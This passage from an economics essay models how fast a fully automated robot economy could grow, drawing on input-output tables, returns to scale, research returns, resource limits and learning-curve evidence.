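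Studies estimate this elasticity from modest wage differences, such as those between regions or over a few years, but Binder applies it to a twelvefold fall in the cost of labour. If labour becomes 12.5 times cheaper and the cost of machinery stays the same, companies use 2.1 times as much labour per machine at an elasticity of 0.3, and 5.9 times as much at 0.7. No wage data can show which is closer for a change this large. In some processes, more labour also can't replace machinery. For example, extra robots around a blast furnace would not let a smaller furnace make the same amount of iron. Binder warns against taking these numbers too seriously.

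The four changes together raise growth to 1.28 a year in his central case, and to 1.41 if every capital good reaches its limit. Delays offset part of each gain.

### Why the economy of 1947 could have copied itself faster

US input-output tables go back to 1947, so Binder could repeat the calculation with free labour for earlier decades. The self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947, and it falls about as much if he first removes the offices and services for staff.

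American industry greatly raised its output per worker over the same period, but mostly by giving each worker more and better machines, and the capital needed for each unit of output rose too. Once robots supply the labour, only the capital matters. The steel mill with 50 workers is typical of 1947, and the one with five is typical of 2017.

Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. This seems to point the other way, since better machines should be able to copy themselves faster. But industry also gave machines many tasks that people used to do by hand, and each of those tasks then needed its own capital. An automated economy might do best with modern machines for the tasks that machines already did in 1947 and robots for the rest, but no table from any year describes that combination.

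An older calculation offers some indirect support. Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966), in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, calculated that American output could have multiplied 1.92-fold a year with the methods of 1919, 2.24-fold with those of 1929, 2.39-fold with those of 1939 and 2.22-fold with those of 1947. The rise up to 1939 is the opposite of Binder's trend, but their tables recorded only what industries bought each year, not the capital they owned. Hamburger and colleagues expected this omission to push their results up over time, because factories were coming to depend more on lasting equipment. The fall in 1947, they thought, was probably due to a different team having compiled the data. They also considered all their rates unreasonably high.

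### Choosing the best method from five different years

If older methods need less capital, a robot economy could bring some of them back. Binder tests this with tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, treating each year's economy as an island with its own methods. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. Each must provide its own construction and business services, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 builders and law firms. A computer program finds the combination of methods that gives the fastest growth.

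Binder judges 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 table similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years. He sorts them into three groups. In the most reliable group, he compares physical amounts, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. In the second, he also compares physical amounts, but the products have changed somewhat. In the third, he has to compare sales adjusted for inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017.

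| Methods allowed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and services for staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Best of five years, most reliable group only, without offices and services for staff | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Best of five years, all three groups, with better management and cheaper capital as well | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

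*All rows include delays and robots and computing at central cost. The last two rows leave out the elasticity calculation, because older methods already use more labour.*

The program takes most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987. The 1.12 in the fourth row is the best-supported of the faster figures because it depends on physical comparisons and on the change Binder trusts most. The figures near the top of his range depend on much weaker comparisons.

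Measuring inputs in dollars does little harm within one year, but comparing years is harder because a dollar bought different machinery in 1987 than in 2017, even after adjusting for inflation. If a modern machine tool cuts twice as many parts as an old one but the price index records only half of that improvement, the old tool looks like a better bargain than it is. Hamburger and colleagues warned that price adjustments do not solve the problem of changing quality in their own data. The problem matters a great deal here because machinery makes up about a sixth of output in the fastest-growing economy.

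Choosing the best of several tables can also turn errors into apparent gains. If one table misses some of an industry's inputs, its method looks more efficient than it is, and the program selects it. When Hamburger and colleagues combined their four years, the expansion factor rose from 2.39 to 3.09. The program took its methods for minerals, metals and fuel from 1919, the year with the slowest growth of the four. Perhaps heavy industry really was efficient in 1919, but the table may have missed some of its inputs. Binder's data are much more detailed, with 192 industries for 1947 against the nine that Hamburger and colleagues used. He also tried adding tables for 1967, 1977 and 1997, and the program made almost no use of them. This is mildly reassuring, since three more tables would also have brought new errors that could look like gains.

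The oldest data has some weaknesses of its own. Binder has no detailed record of what capital each industry owned in 1947, so he uses the 1963 mix. He also assumes that running day and night would have raised plants' output as much in every year as in 2017. If factories in 1947 already ran closer to their limits than those in 2017, their methods would need more capital than he calculates.

The results also depend on how long wood takes to supply. Binder assumes about three months, because loggers can cut existing forests. If wood took a year to grow, the growth rates from the combined tables would fall by 0.15 to 0.45, and real trees take decades. Builders could use other materials, but that would be another change of method with its own costs.

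Binder did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores and costlier fuel for the redesigned economy. Doubling the capital needed for mining, oil and gas lowered the growth estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* from 0.79 to 0.70 a year before delays, but older methods may need more or less of these materials than current ones. Some of the capital industry has added since 1947 cuts pollution, such as the filters on power-station chimneys. An economy that went back to the old plants would have to accept their smoke or pay for the filters again.

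## Returns to scale: when growth speeds up and when it slows

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes in all its growth rates that an economy ten times larger would work the same way, with ten times as many of the same factories. Under that assumption, the doubling time stays constant. Each doubling would be faster than the last if a larger economy got more out of each machine, and slower if it got less.

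Returns to scale describe how an economy's output changes when all its inputs grow by the same proportion. If all inputs double, output doubles under constant returns, more than doubles under increasing returns and less than doubles under decreasing returns.

Take an economy that reinvests everything it makes and whose machines never wear out. If its output is proportional to *K*^*r*, where *K* is its capital, then

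growth rate of capital = constant × *K*^(*r*−1).

Each time capital doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*r*−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last.

| Exponent *r* | Output when capital doubles | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
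| 1.1 | 2.14 times | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 3 months | 5.8 years |

*The first doubling takes one year in every row.*

A small departure from constant returns has little effect on the first few doublings but a large effect on later ones. With an exponent of 1.1, all future doublings combined would take less than 15 years, and with 1.2, less than eight. With an exponent below one, growth slows but never stops, unless machines wear out.

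### Copying factories and building bigger ones

The argument for constant returns is that a second copy of every mine, steel mill, power station and robot should produce as much as the first. Erdil and Besiroglu call this the replication argument. It implies that returns are at least constant, because an economy that can copy itself may also find a more productive use for twice the inputs. But the argument only works if the economy can copy every input, including land.

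One better use for extra inputs is to build larger plants. Chemical engineers have a rule of thumb that the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. Under this six-tenths rule, a tank with twice the capacity costs about 1.5 times as much, and one with ten times the capacity about four times as much. The main reason is that doubling a tank's length, width and height multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so each litre needs half as much steel.

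If the rule applied to the whole economy at every size, *r* would be about 1.7, and each doubling would take less than two-thirds as long as the last. In practice the savings run out. A tank that holds gas under pressure needs thicker walls as it gets wider, so the steel it needs rises in proportion to its volume. Some parts become too big for roads and cranes. A larger plant has to ship its products further, and each breakdown stops more production. Robots and lathes gain little from size because they have to fit the parts they work on.

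Once plants reach their best size, companies expand by building more of them. Large American refineries and chemical works have probably captured most of this gain already, so the production tables already include it. Constant returns are therefore a reasonable assumption for copying today's industry. (Costs also fall as companies gain experience, but that depends on how much they have ever produced, not on the size of their plants.)

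### Land, and how Britain escaped it

An economy that can copy everything except land and other natural resources has decreasing returns. The usual formula gives each input an exponent equal to its share of income. If natural resources receive 5%, everything else has a combined exponent of 0.95. Doubling everything else then raises output by 93%, and each doubling takes about 3.5% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, the economy would grow 71% as fast as at the start, or half as fast if the resource share were 10%.

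Even slow technical progress makes up for such a small drag. In the version of this model that Trammell and Korinek describe, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. If technology improves by 1% a year, a fully automated economy with a resource share of 5% eventually grows 20% a year. With human workers, the same progress leads to growth of about 1.5% a year.

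Land once limited growth much more than it does now. Before steam power, most of Britain's energy came from fields and woods, as food for people, fodder for animals and wood for fires. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell and fewer workers shared the same land. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated in a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that productivity began to rise after 1600. Between 1750 and 1800, the population grew by about 45%, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages held steady. Over the next 60 years, wages grew more than in the previous 200. Land rents stayed nearly flat from 1750, although more people and machines on the same land should have pushed them up, so land had evidently become less important to production.

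Coal is the most likely reason. A coal mine takes up very little land for the energy it supplies, and steam engines could turn that energy into mechanical work. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found in 2020 that being close to coalfields explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

The timing fits, although coal may not be the only cause. Britain also imported cotton, timber and food grown on other countries' land, which the world as a whole cannot do. Even so, the episode is a good precedent for an input in fixed supply no longer limiting growth once people found a substitute. Full automation would likewise stop labour from limiting growth.

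### Why ideas give increasing returns

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of factories can use the same design, while only one factory can use a given tonne of steel. Research that cuts a furnace's fuel use by a tenth costs the same whether the economy has 100 furnaces or 1,000, but it saves ten times as much fuel in the larger economy.

An economy that doubles in size can therefore both copy its factories, which doubles output, and pay for more research, which improves every factory. Together, these more than double output. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* applies the same reasoning to AI. With twice the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a more efficient one.

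This may be why growth sped up in the distant past. Tom Davidson, in a summary of his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, describes a loop in which new ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World output took about 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago and takes 20 to 30 years now. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so new ideas no longer led to more people, and growth in those countries has not sped up since 1900. AI could restart the loop, because the extra output from its ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas.

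There is little historical evidence for this loop. Five regions that were isolated from one another rank in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts, but five is a very small sample. Most research on long-run growth instead emphasises a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. Hansen and Prescott, for example, model firms switching to methods that need less land once technology makes this profitable. Davidson notes that such theories give less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

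### The research equation

Economists usually describe the search for ideas with one equation:

growth rate of technology = constant × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *λ* measures crowding among researchers. If *λ* is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find. If *β* is three, the same researchers make progress an eighth as fast once technology has doubled.

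Steady progress therefore requires more and more research. Technology can keep growing at a constant rate only if

*λ* × growth rate of research effort = *β* × growth rate of technology.

Technology then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated it at about a third for the American economy. Research effort has therefore had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, and doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about a quarter.

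Other estimates are higher. Trammell and Korinek report that Ekerdt and Wu estimated about 0.6 after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as more people joined the profession. AIs doing research would avoid that problem, because companies could copy the best ones. For computer chips, the ratio is around five, but only if chip research has gained nothing from other fields, which is unlikely. For AI software, it is above one if research effort means only the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also counts the computing power that researchers use. The world's stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the staff of the leading AI companies, so leaving out computing power makes the return look too high.

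### The condition for acceleration

Suppose an economy doubles its research effort and every physical input that it can copy. If those inputs have a share *m* in production, copying them multiplies output by 2^*m*, and better technology eventually multiplies it by a further 2^(*λ*/*β*). Output more than doubles, and growth accelerates, if

*m* + *λ*/*β* > 1.

With a resource share of 5 to 10%, *m* is 0.90 to 0.95. Adding a research return of a third raises *m* to between 1.23 and 1.28, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

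The return to research has to exceed one by itself only when research must sustain its own expansion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on AI research, explains that if the return is above one, each doubling of effort yields more than enough progress to produce the next, and if it is below one, progress slows. In a fully automated economy, however, copying factories supplies most of the growth, so new ideas only have to make up for the 5 to 10% of inputs that nobody can copy.

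The result depends on that share staying small.

| Resource share | *m* + *λ*/*β* | Output when everything else doubles | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28 | 2.43 times | 18% shorter |
| 10% | 1.23 | 2.35 times | 15% shorter |
| 20% | 1.13 | 2.19 times | 9% shorter |
| 33% | 1.00 | 2.00 times | the same |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.78 times | 12% longer |
| 80% | 0.53 | 1.45 times | 38% longer |

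*Research return of one third, if technology keeps pace with the economy.*

In reality, technology would lag behind. Solving the equations for capital and technology together, with *λ* at one and a resource share of 5%, gives doublings that are each about 14% shorter than the last, instead of 18%.

The economy would also take some time to reach that stage. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when research effort starts growing at 60% a year along with the rest of the economy. Technical progress would eventually reach 20% a year. With *λ* at one, progress would take about five years to reach half that rate, and by then the economy would be 19 times as large. With *λ* at 0.5, it would take almost ten years, and the economy would be about 360 times as large. So growth in the first few doublings would come mostly from copying.

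Adding many AI researchers at the start would shorten the wait for faster progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them if software became as efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. But a single doubling of today's research effort would bring the faster progress forward by only about a year in the example above.

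### If resources grow scarce

Natural resources keep a 5% share of income only if companies can replace them with other inputs fairly easily, at an elasticity of substitution of one. If replacing them is harder, resources become more expensive as the other inputs multiply, and their share of income rises. Growth stops accelerating when that share reaches a third.

How soon that happens depends heavily on the elasticity. If the supply of resources is fixed and the elasticity is 0.5, their share rises from 5% to a third once everything else has grown 9.5-fold, a little over three doublings. At an elasticity of 0.8, everything else has to grow about 8,000-fold, or 13 doublings.

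Trammell and Korinek point out that estimates for energy and other resources are often far below one over short periods but much higher over longer ones. They suggest that the share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to get more from each unit of resources. An economy that doubled every year would have much less time to adjust, so the short-run estimates may be a better guide to it than the long-run ones. If output grew only as fast as people learned to use resources better, a research return of a third would be too low to sustain even steady growth, and growth would slow despite full automation.

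However, a fixed supply is too strict an assumption for the early doublings. Mines can expand, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about six doublings at today's density. Binder instead treats scarcity as a need for more equipment in mines and wells, which lowers his estimate of the growth rate by only about a tenth.

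### What the growth models predict

For Trammell and Korinek, whether growth accelerates depends on what AI automates. If machines can do all production but technology stands still, growth is fast but steady. If machines can do research but people still do the rest of the work, a return to research of a third does not cause explosive growth. Technical progress would speed up temporarily, then settle at half the rate of population growth, up from a third. If machines do both, growth accelerates at almost any return to research, as long as the resource share stays near 5%.

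Erdil and Besiroglu use the same condition with Bloom's figure of 0.32, so growth accelerates if the inputs that an economy can copy together have a share above 0.68. They believe that labour and capital are well above this today. Their main worry is that some other input can't be multiplied quickly. Growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the agricultural era and has met one such obstacle, a slowdown in population growth. From this, they calculate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth sped up tenfold again. That figure is little more than a guess because it is based on a single obstacle. Their final estimate is much lower, partly because they see so much unused land and energy.

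In 2021, Davidson put the chance of 30% annual growth this century at 10% or more, and gave at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the world economy took about 50 years to double. The slowdown would happen if AI did not take over research and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Both figures reflect his doubts at the time about whether human-level AI would arrive this century, and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. His estimate that 30% growth has a more than one in three chance if human-level AI arrives in time is therefore more useful now.

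### Infinite output

Taken literally, these equations predict infinite output on a definite date, which is impossible. Any formula for rapid growth that ignores limits eventually gives impossible results. A model of bacteria in a dish can be right about the first day even though it is wrong about the second week, when the food has run out. That impossibility rules out endless acceleration, but it does not determine how many times output would double first.

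The acceleration could end if resources grew scarce or useful ideas ran out. Trammell and Korinek note that if the stock of ideas to discover is finite, *β* must eventually rise without limit and progress must stop. Construction delays would slow the acceleration much sooner, because they hold growth back more as it gets faster.

### How far research can speed up

In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell says research progress must have a maximum rate, even though the research equation allows any rate given enough researchers. Adding engineers to improve a factory's assembly line would speed up progress at first, but there is a limit to what any number of them could achieve in five minutes. If research as a whole has such a limit, automating it would raise growth towards that limit without causing lasting acceleration.

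The available estimates cannot settle this, because Bloom and colleagues measured only the ratio of *λ* to *β*. A return of a third could mean that *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, or that *λ* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.3. The condition for acceleration is the same in both cases, but the speed differs. Ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if *λ* is 1, but only 26% faster if *λ* is 0.1. In that second case, the five-year wait in the earlier example becomes almost 50 years, and the economy would reach other limits long before better technology made much difference.

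AI might raise the ceiling, because Trammell attributes much of the crowding to how slowly human brains communicate. A company with more computing power could build a larger AI instead of adding more separate researchers, and one large AI may divide up a project better than many researchers can. He therefore thinks the simple equation could be wrong in either direction.

The need to make a profit could limit research too. A company pays for an invention only if it can earn the money back before a competitor makes something better, so few companies would pay for inventions if they came too quickly. Trammell sees a version of this among AI developers, whose customers quickly switch to whoever has the best new model. Governments that wanted faster progress could pay for the research themselves.

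### Waiting for experiments

Many ideas need physical testing, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the tests. Davidson considers bottlenecks such as slow experiments one of the strongest objections to explosive growth.

There are already signs of this in science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

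The problem is worse in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that mathematicians and programmers can often test an idea entirely on a computer. A biologist who wants to check a predicted protein has to make it. About a quarter of all the scientists said physical experiments or data collection were now their main constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

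The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also asked scientists what they thought had changed and did not measure how many discoveries they made. In another survey, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of researchers on a special ChatGPT plan expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these researchers had signed up for the plan, so they were probably enthusiasts, and all three authors work for or with OpenAI.

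Neither survey describes a fully automated economy, where robots could run the experiments and the number of laboratories could grow as fast as the number of factories. That would clear a backlog of ideas waiting for lab space. AI could also choose more carefully what to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that this choice will become a central problem once reasoning is abundant.

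More laboratories would not speed up development when each test depends on the result of the last. If a new alloy needs five rounds of testing, each lasting six months, it will take two and a half years to develop, however many laboratories there are. An economy that doubles every year would grow to almost six times its original size in that time, and all the factories it built would use the old alloy.

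## Learning curves: falling costs as output accumulates

Companies also find better methods by making more of a product. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time total output of that model doubled. Later researchers found the same pattern in whole industries, from beer to memory chips. They call it Wright's law, and the falling cost a learning curve or experience curve. If robots and the factories that make them follow such a curve, each doubling of their number would make the next one cheaper and quicker.

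### Wright's law

As a formula,

cost of a unit = starting cost × *Z*^(−*b*).

Here *Z* is cumulative output (everything ever produced) as a multiple of its starting level. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the cost halves after *d* = 1/*b* doublings. If *b* is 0.32, for example, the cost falls 20% per doubling and halves after about three doublings.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six formulas on price and output data for 62 products. It uses the data up to a past year to forecast later costs, then compares the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, by a small margin. *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (Magee and Devezas, 2016) reprints the annual rates of price decline and output growth for 57 of the products. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *b*.

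| Product | Period | Price fall per doubling | Doublings that halve the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1969–2005 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 1972–2007 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Solar panels | 1977–2009 | 29% | 2.0 |
| Electric power | 1940–1968 | 21% | 2.9 |
| Primary aluminium | 1930–1968 | 16% | 4.0 |
| Wind turbines | 1982–2000 | 10% | 6.7 |
| Primary magnesium | 1930–1968 | 10% | 6.8 |

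*Prices adjusted for inflation.*

These rates are rough, since three series for wind power give 5, 7 and 14 doublings. The median for the 40 chemicals and metals is about two, but aluminium and magnesium need four to nine. The list has no steel, cement or machine tools, which robot factories would need in large amounts. Collections like this come from published examples, so they probably favour products that improved. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) warn of this bias in their own similar dataset in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

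The price of solar panels fell 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments from 1976 to 2025, to about $0.09 per watt, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap. Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, including 706 that year, so the next doubling will take four and a half years at the current pace. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a similar pattern in space launch, where the cost per kilogram falls 0.34% for each 1% rise in cumulative payload, or 21% per doubling.

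Battery packs cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of about 16% a year, according to figures from Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Calculating a learning rate would also require figures for cumulative output. The evidence is weakest for robots. Forethought quotes an estimate from the investment firm ARK Invest that their cost halves with each doubling of cumulative output, but notes that ARK provides no raw data.

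### From cheaper robots to accelerating growth

Forethought argues that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. In the simplest model of a robot economy, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If each new machine takes half as much machine time and material to build, the same stock builds twice as many, and the growth rate exactly doubles if machines don't wear out.

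But the machines in that model include mines, factories and power stations, and in Binder's calculation cheaper robots alone would barely raise growth.

Suppose, then, that the cost of all capital halves every *d* doublings, and that cumulative output grows in step with the capital stock. When the stock is *K* times its starting size,

growth rate = *g*₀ × *K*^(1/*d*),

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. Solving this equation for the time it takes to reach size *K* gives

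*t* = (*d*/*g*₀) × (1 − *K*^(−1/*d*)).

As *K* rises without limit, the last term shrinks to zero and *t* approaches *d*/*g*₀, so output becomes infinite after a finite time. If the economy starts at a pace that would double it in a year, *g*₀ is 0.69 and that time is 1.44 × *d* years.

| Doublings that halve the cost (*d*) | Years until infinite output | Growth rate after 13 doublings, compared with the start | Doubling time by then |
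|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 8,192 times | 1 hour |
| 3 | 4.3 | 20 times | 18 days |
| 5 | 7.2 | 6 times | 2 months |
| 10 | 14 | 2.5 times | 5 months |

Thirteen doublings would make the economy about 8,000 times larger. If energy use grew by the same factor, it would nearly equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If *d* is three, the growth rate would rise only about twentyfold over those doublings.

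The formula must fail before its end date. With *d* at three, it puts every doubling after the 13th, however many there are, into 11 weeks. No factory could be designed, supplied and built on that schedule, and construction lags would slow growth well before the end date. When the formula gives a doubling time of 18 days, a five-week wait before new capital starts working would lengthen it to 36 days, and a six-month wait would lengthen it to about 12 weeks.

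### Doublings until the Earth is full

Forethought collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

It concludes that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The figures for the whole economy and for Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, come from the study by Bloom and colleagues, which measures research effort rather than units produced. The 3 is the reciprocal of the same research return of one third, and it can substitute for a learning curve only if research grows as fast as the number of robots.

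Forethought then asks how fast the number of robots could be doubling by the time the Earth is full of them. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. 5% of that could power 10^14 robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so their number could grow a billionfold, which would take about 30 doublings.

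Forethought calculates that a doubling time of one year would shorten to a few days if costs halve with every five doublings of cumulative output, to a few hours if they halve with every three, and to less than a second if they halve with every one. Its main text summarises these results as less than a day, which leaves out the cautious estimate of a few days.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the 5 million industrial robots already in factories leaves about six fewer doublings, which lengthens the middle estimate from nine hours to more than a day. Counting from the whole economy leaves far fewer. People now use roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, so energy use could grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it reached the same 5% of sunlight.

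| Doublings that halve the cost | Final doubling time, counting from 100,000 robots | Final doubling time, counting from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 18 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6–7 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3.5 months |

The whole economy is a better starting point than robots alone for estimating how fast costs will fall. The first million humanoid robots may well be much cheaper than the first thousand, but nearly all the capital in a robot economy is steel mills, power stations, buildings and machine tools, which companies have been making for a century or more. Forethought concedes that capital with a less favourable learning curve could slow growth.

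Past production also delays the next doubling of cumulative output. An industry whose output has long grown 3% a year has a cumulative output of about 33 times its current yearly output. If an economy of such industries began doubling every year, its capital would multiply about 24-fold before its cumulative output had doubled once. With *d* at three, output would then become infinite after about eight years instead of about four, and the doubling time after 13 doublings would be 51 days instead of 18.

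### Whether output causes the fall in cost

Learning-curve forecasts assume that producing more makes things cheaper. Costs may instead fall with time, as researchers and other industries come up with improvements. Falling costs can also raise output, because customers buy more of whatever gets cheaper.

Ordinary data can hardly separate these explanations. Nagy and colleagues found that output tends to grow at a steady rate, so cumulative output does too, or nearly so. A general version of Moore's law, which predicts costs from time alone, therefore fits nearly as well as Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues found the same for 51 products and stress that nobody has established that rising output causes costs to fall.

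Whether costs fall with cumulative output or with time matters most when growth suddenly speeds up. Suppose output has been doubling every three years while costs halved every nine. If the economy then begins to double every year, costs will halve in three years under Wright's law and then fall even faster. If time is the cause, they will still take nine years to halve. In that case, the economy would take nine years to double 13 times, and its doubling time would then be six months, compared with 18 days after the same number of doublings under Wright's law.

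The Second World War offers a better test, because the army ordered what it needed at the front regardless of price, and output rose and fell sharply. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped, yet labour hours per car kept falling. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses three American wartime datasets to separate the effect of experience from a steady trend over time.

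| Wartime data | Fall per doubling due to experience | Doublings that halve the cost | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour on aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 5 | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 18 | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 9 | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. This is good evidence that output lowers costs, but by much less than ordinary learning curves suggest. When they left out the time trend, labour per unit fell 20% per doubling, the classic figure. The result for contract prices is fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch is given its own trend.

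A robot economy would have to reduce something closer to unit costs and contract prices than to hours of labour. If costs halved with every nine to 18 doublings of cumulative output, 13 doublings would make the economy grow only 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast. An economy that began by doubling every year would then double every five to seven months.

These figures could be too low for an automated economy. The wartime time trend may include improvements that spread from other industries, and those would also come faster if every industry were growing fast. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tested for this by adding total war spending to their calculation and found no consistent effect. Factories also mostly kept to fixed designs during the war, while peacetime curves include new generations of a product. *From Sputnik to Starship* separates the two kinds of curve, using "learning curve" for one technology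 and "experience curve" for a whole category.

Some of the cost decline credited to experience may come from research. According to Lafond and colleagues' review of earlier work, costs in one chemical company fell with output most clearly where the company had run research projects on the production process. Companies expect a larger return on such projects when they plan to produce more, so output would still be a cause of falling costs, but only if someone did the research.

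### Cheaper in dollars and cheaper in machines

A learning curve in dollars can hide a rise in the capital needed for each unit. During the Second World War, American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships with fewer and fewer hours of labour. But when the economist Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment in 2001, he found that most of the improvement came from additional capital. Using more capital to save labour helps a country short of workers, but not an economy run by robots, which are themselves capital.

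Suppose a machine costs $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is equipment and materials. If experience cuts the wages to $10 and changes nothing else, the price halves. If robots did the same work for 8% of the wage, as in Binder's central case, that improvement would cut the price by only about 9%, from $44.80 to $40.80.

American industry as a whole has followed this pattern. Its self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947, despite several doublings of cumulative output. This is the strongest evidence against applying dollar learning rates directly to the growth rate. But companies with expensive workers had little reason to save capital, so the decline doesn't show that experience could never help them do it. Once capital became the main cost, the effort that had gone into saving labor would go into saving capital.

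Prices can also move differently from costs. BloombergNEF's press release *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop partly to overcapacity and intense competition. Packs for stationary storage became 45% cheaper in a year, far more than a year's experience could explain. At the end of 2025, solar factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, twice what they shipped. Panel prices fell steeply in 2024, then rose slightly when China regulated the market. If manufacturers sold below cost in those years, the 26% learning rate overstates how much experience lowered their costs.

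### What materials do to the curve

Some costs fall much more slowly than others, and they come to dominate as the rest shrink. If a fifth of a machine's cost could never fall and the rest halved with every three doublings of cumulative output, 13 doublings would make the machine about four times cheaper instead of 20 times. The economy's doubling time would then be about three months instead of 18 days.

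Solar panels are already approaching this stage. ITRPV reports that materials and consumables, such as silver and aluminium, make up most of the non-silicon manufacturing cost, and that further savings on them will be difficult. It expects manufacturers to use about 26% less silicon per wafer, the thin slice that becomes a cell, over the next ten years. Panel prices used to fall by that much with each doubling of cumulative output.

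A permanent floor on costs is too pessimistic for a whole economy, since materials are products too, and mining and smelting also get cheaper as output accumulates. In the long run, total cost then falls only as fast as its slowest-falling component. If half of a machine's cost halved every two doublings of cumulative output and the other half every seven, roughly the rate for magnesium, the machine would cost a seventh as much after 13 doublings. If its whole cost fell at the faster rate, it would cost a ninetieth as much.

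Computer chips avoided this problem because a transistor can work at almost any size. Magee and Devezas estimate that silicon use since 1968 would have grown at least 100,000 times as much if transistors had not shrunk. A crane or a furnace can't shrink like that and still do the same work. Total material use did not fall in any of their 57 cases, even for products that improved quickly, because output grew faster than efficiency.

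### Learning more from each robot

People can improve a product without making much of it. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes models with separate learning rates for research and output. According to the paper, Wright's law applies only once a technology is on the market, and costs may rise before then. A superhuman AI that designed better robots on paper would not need to wait for factory production to reveal the same improvements.

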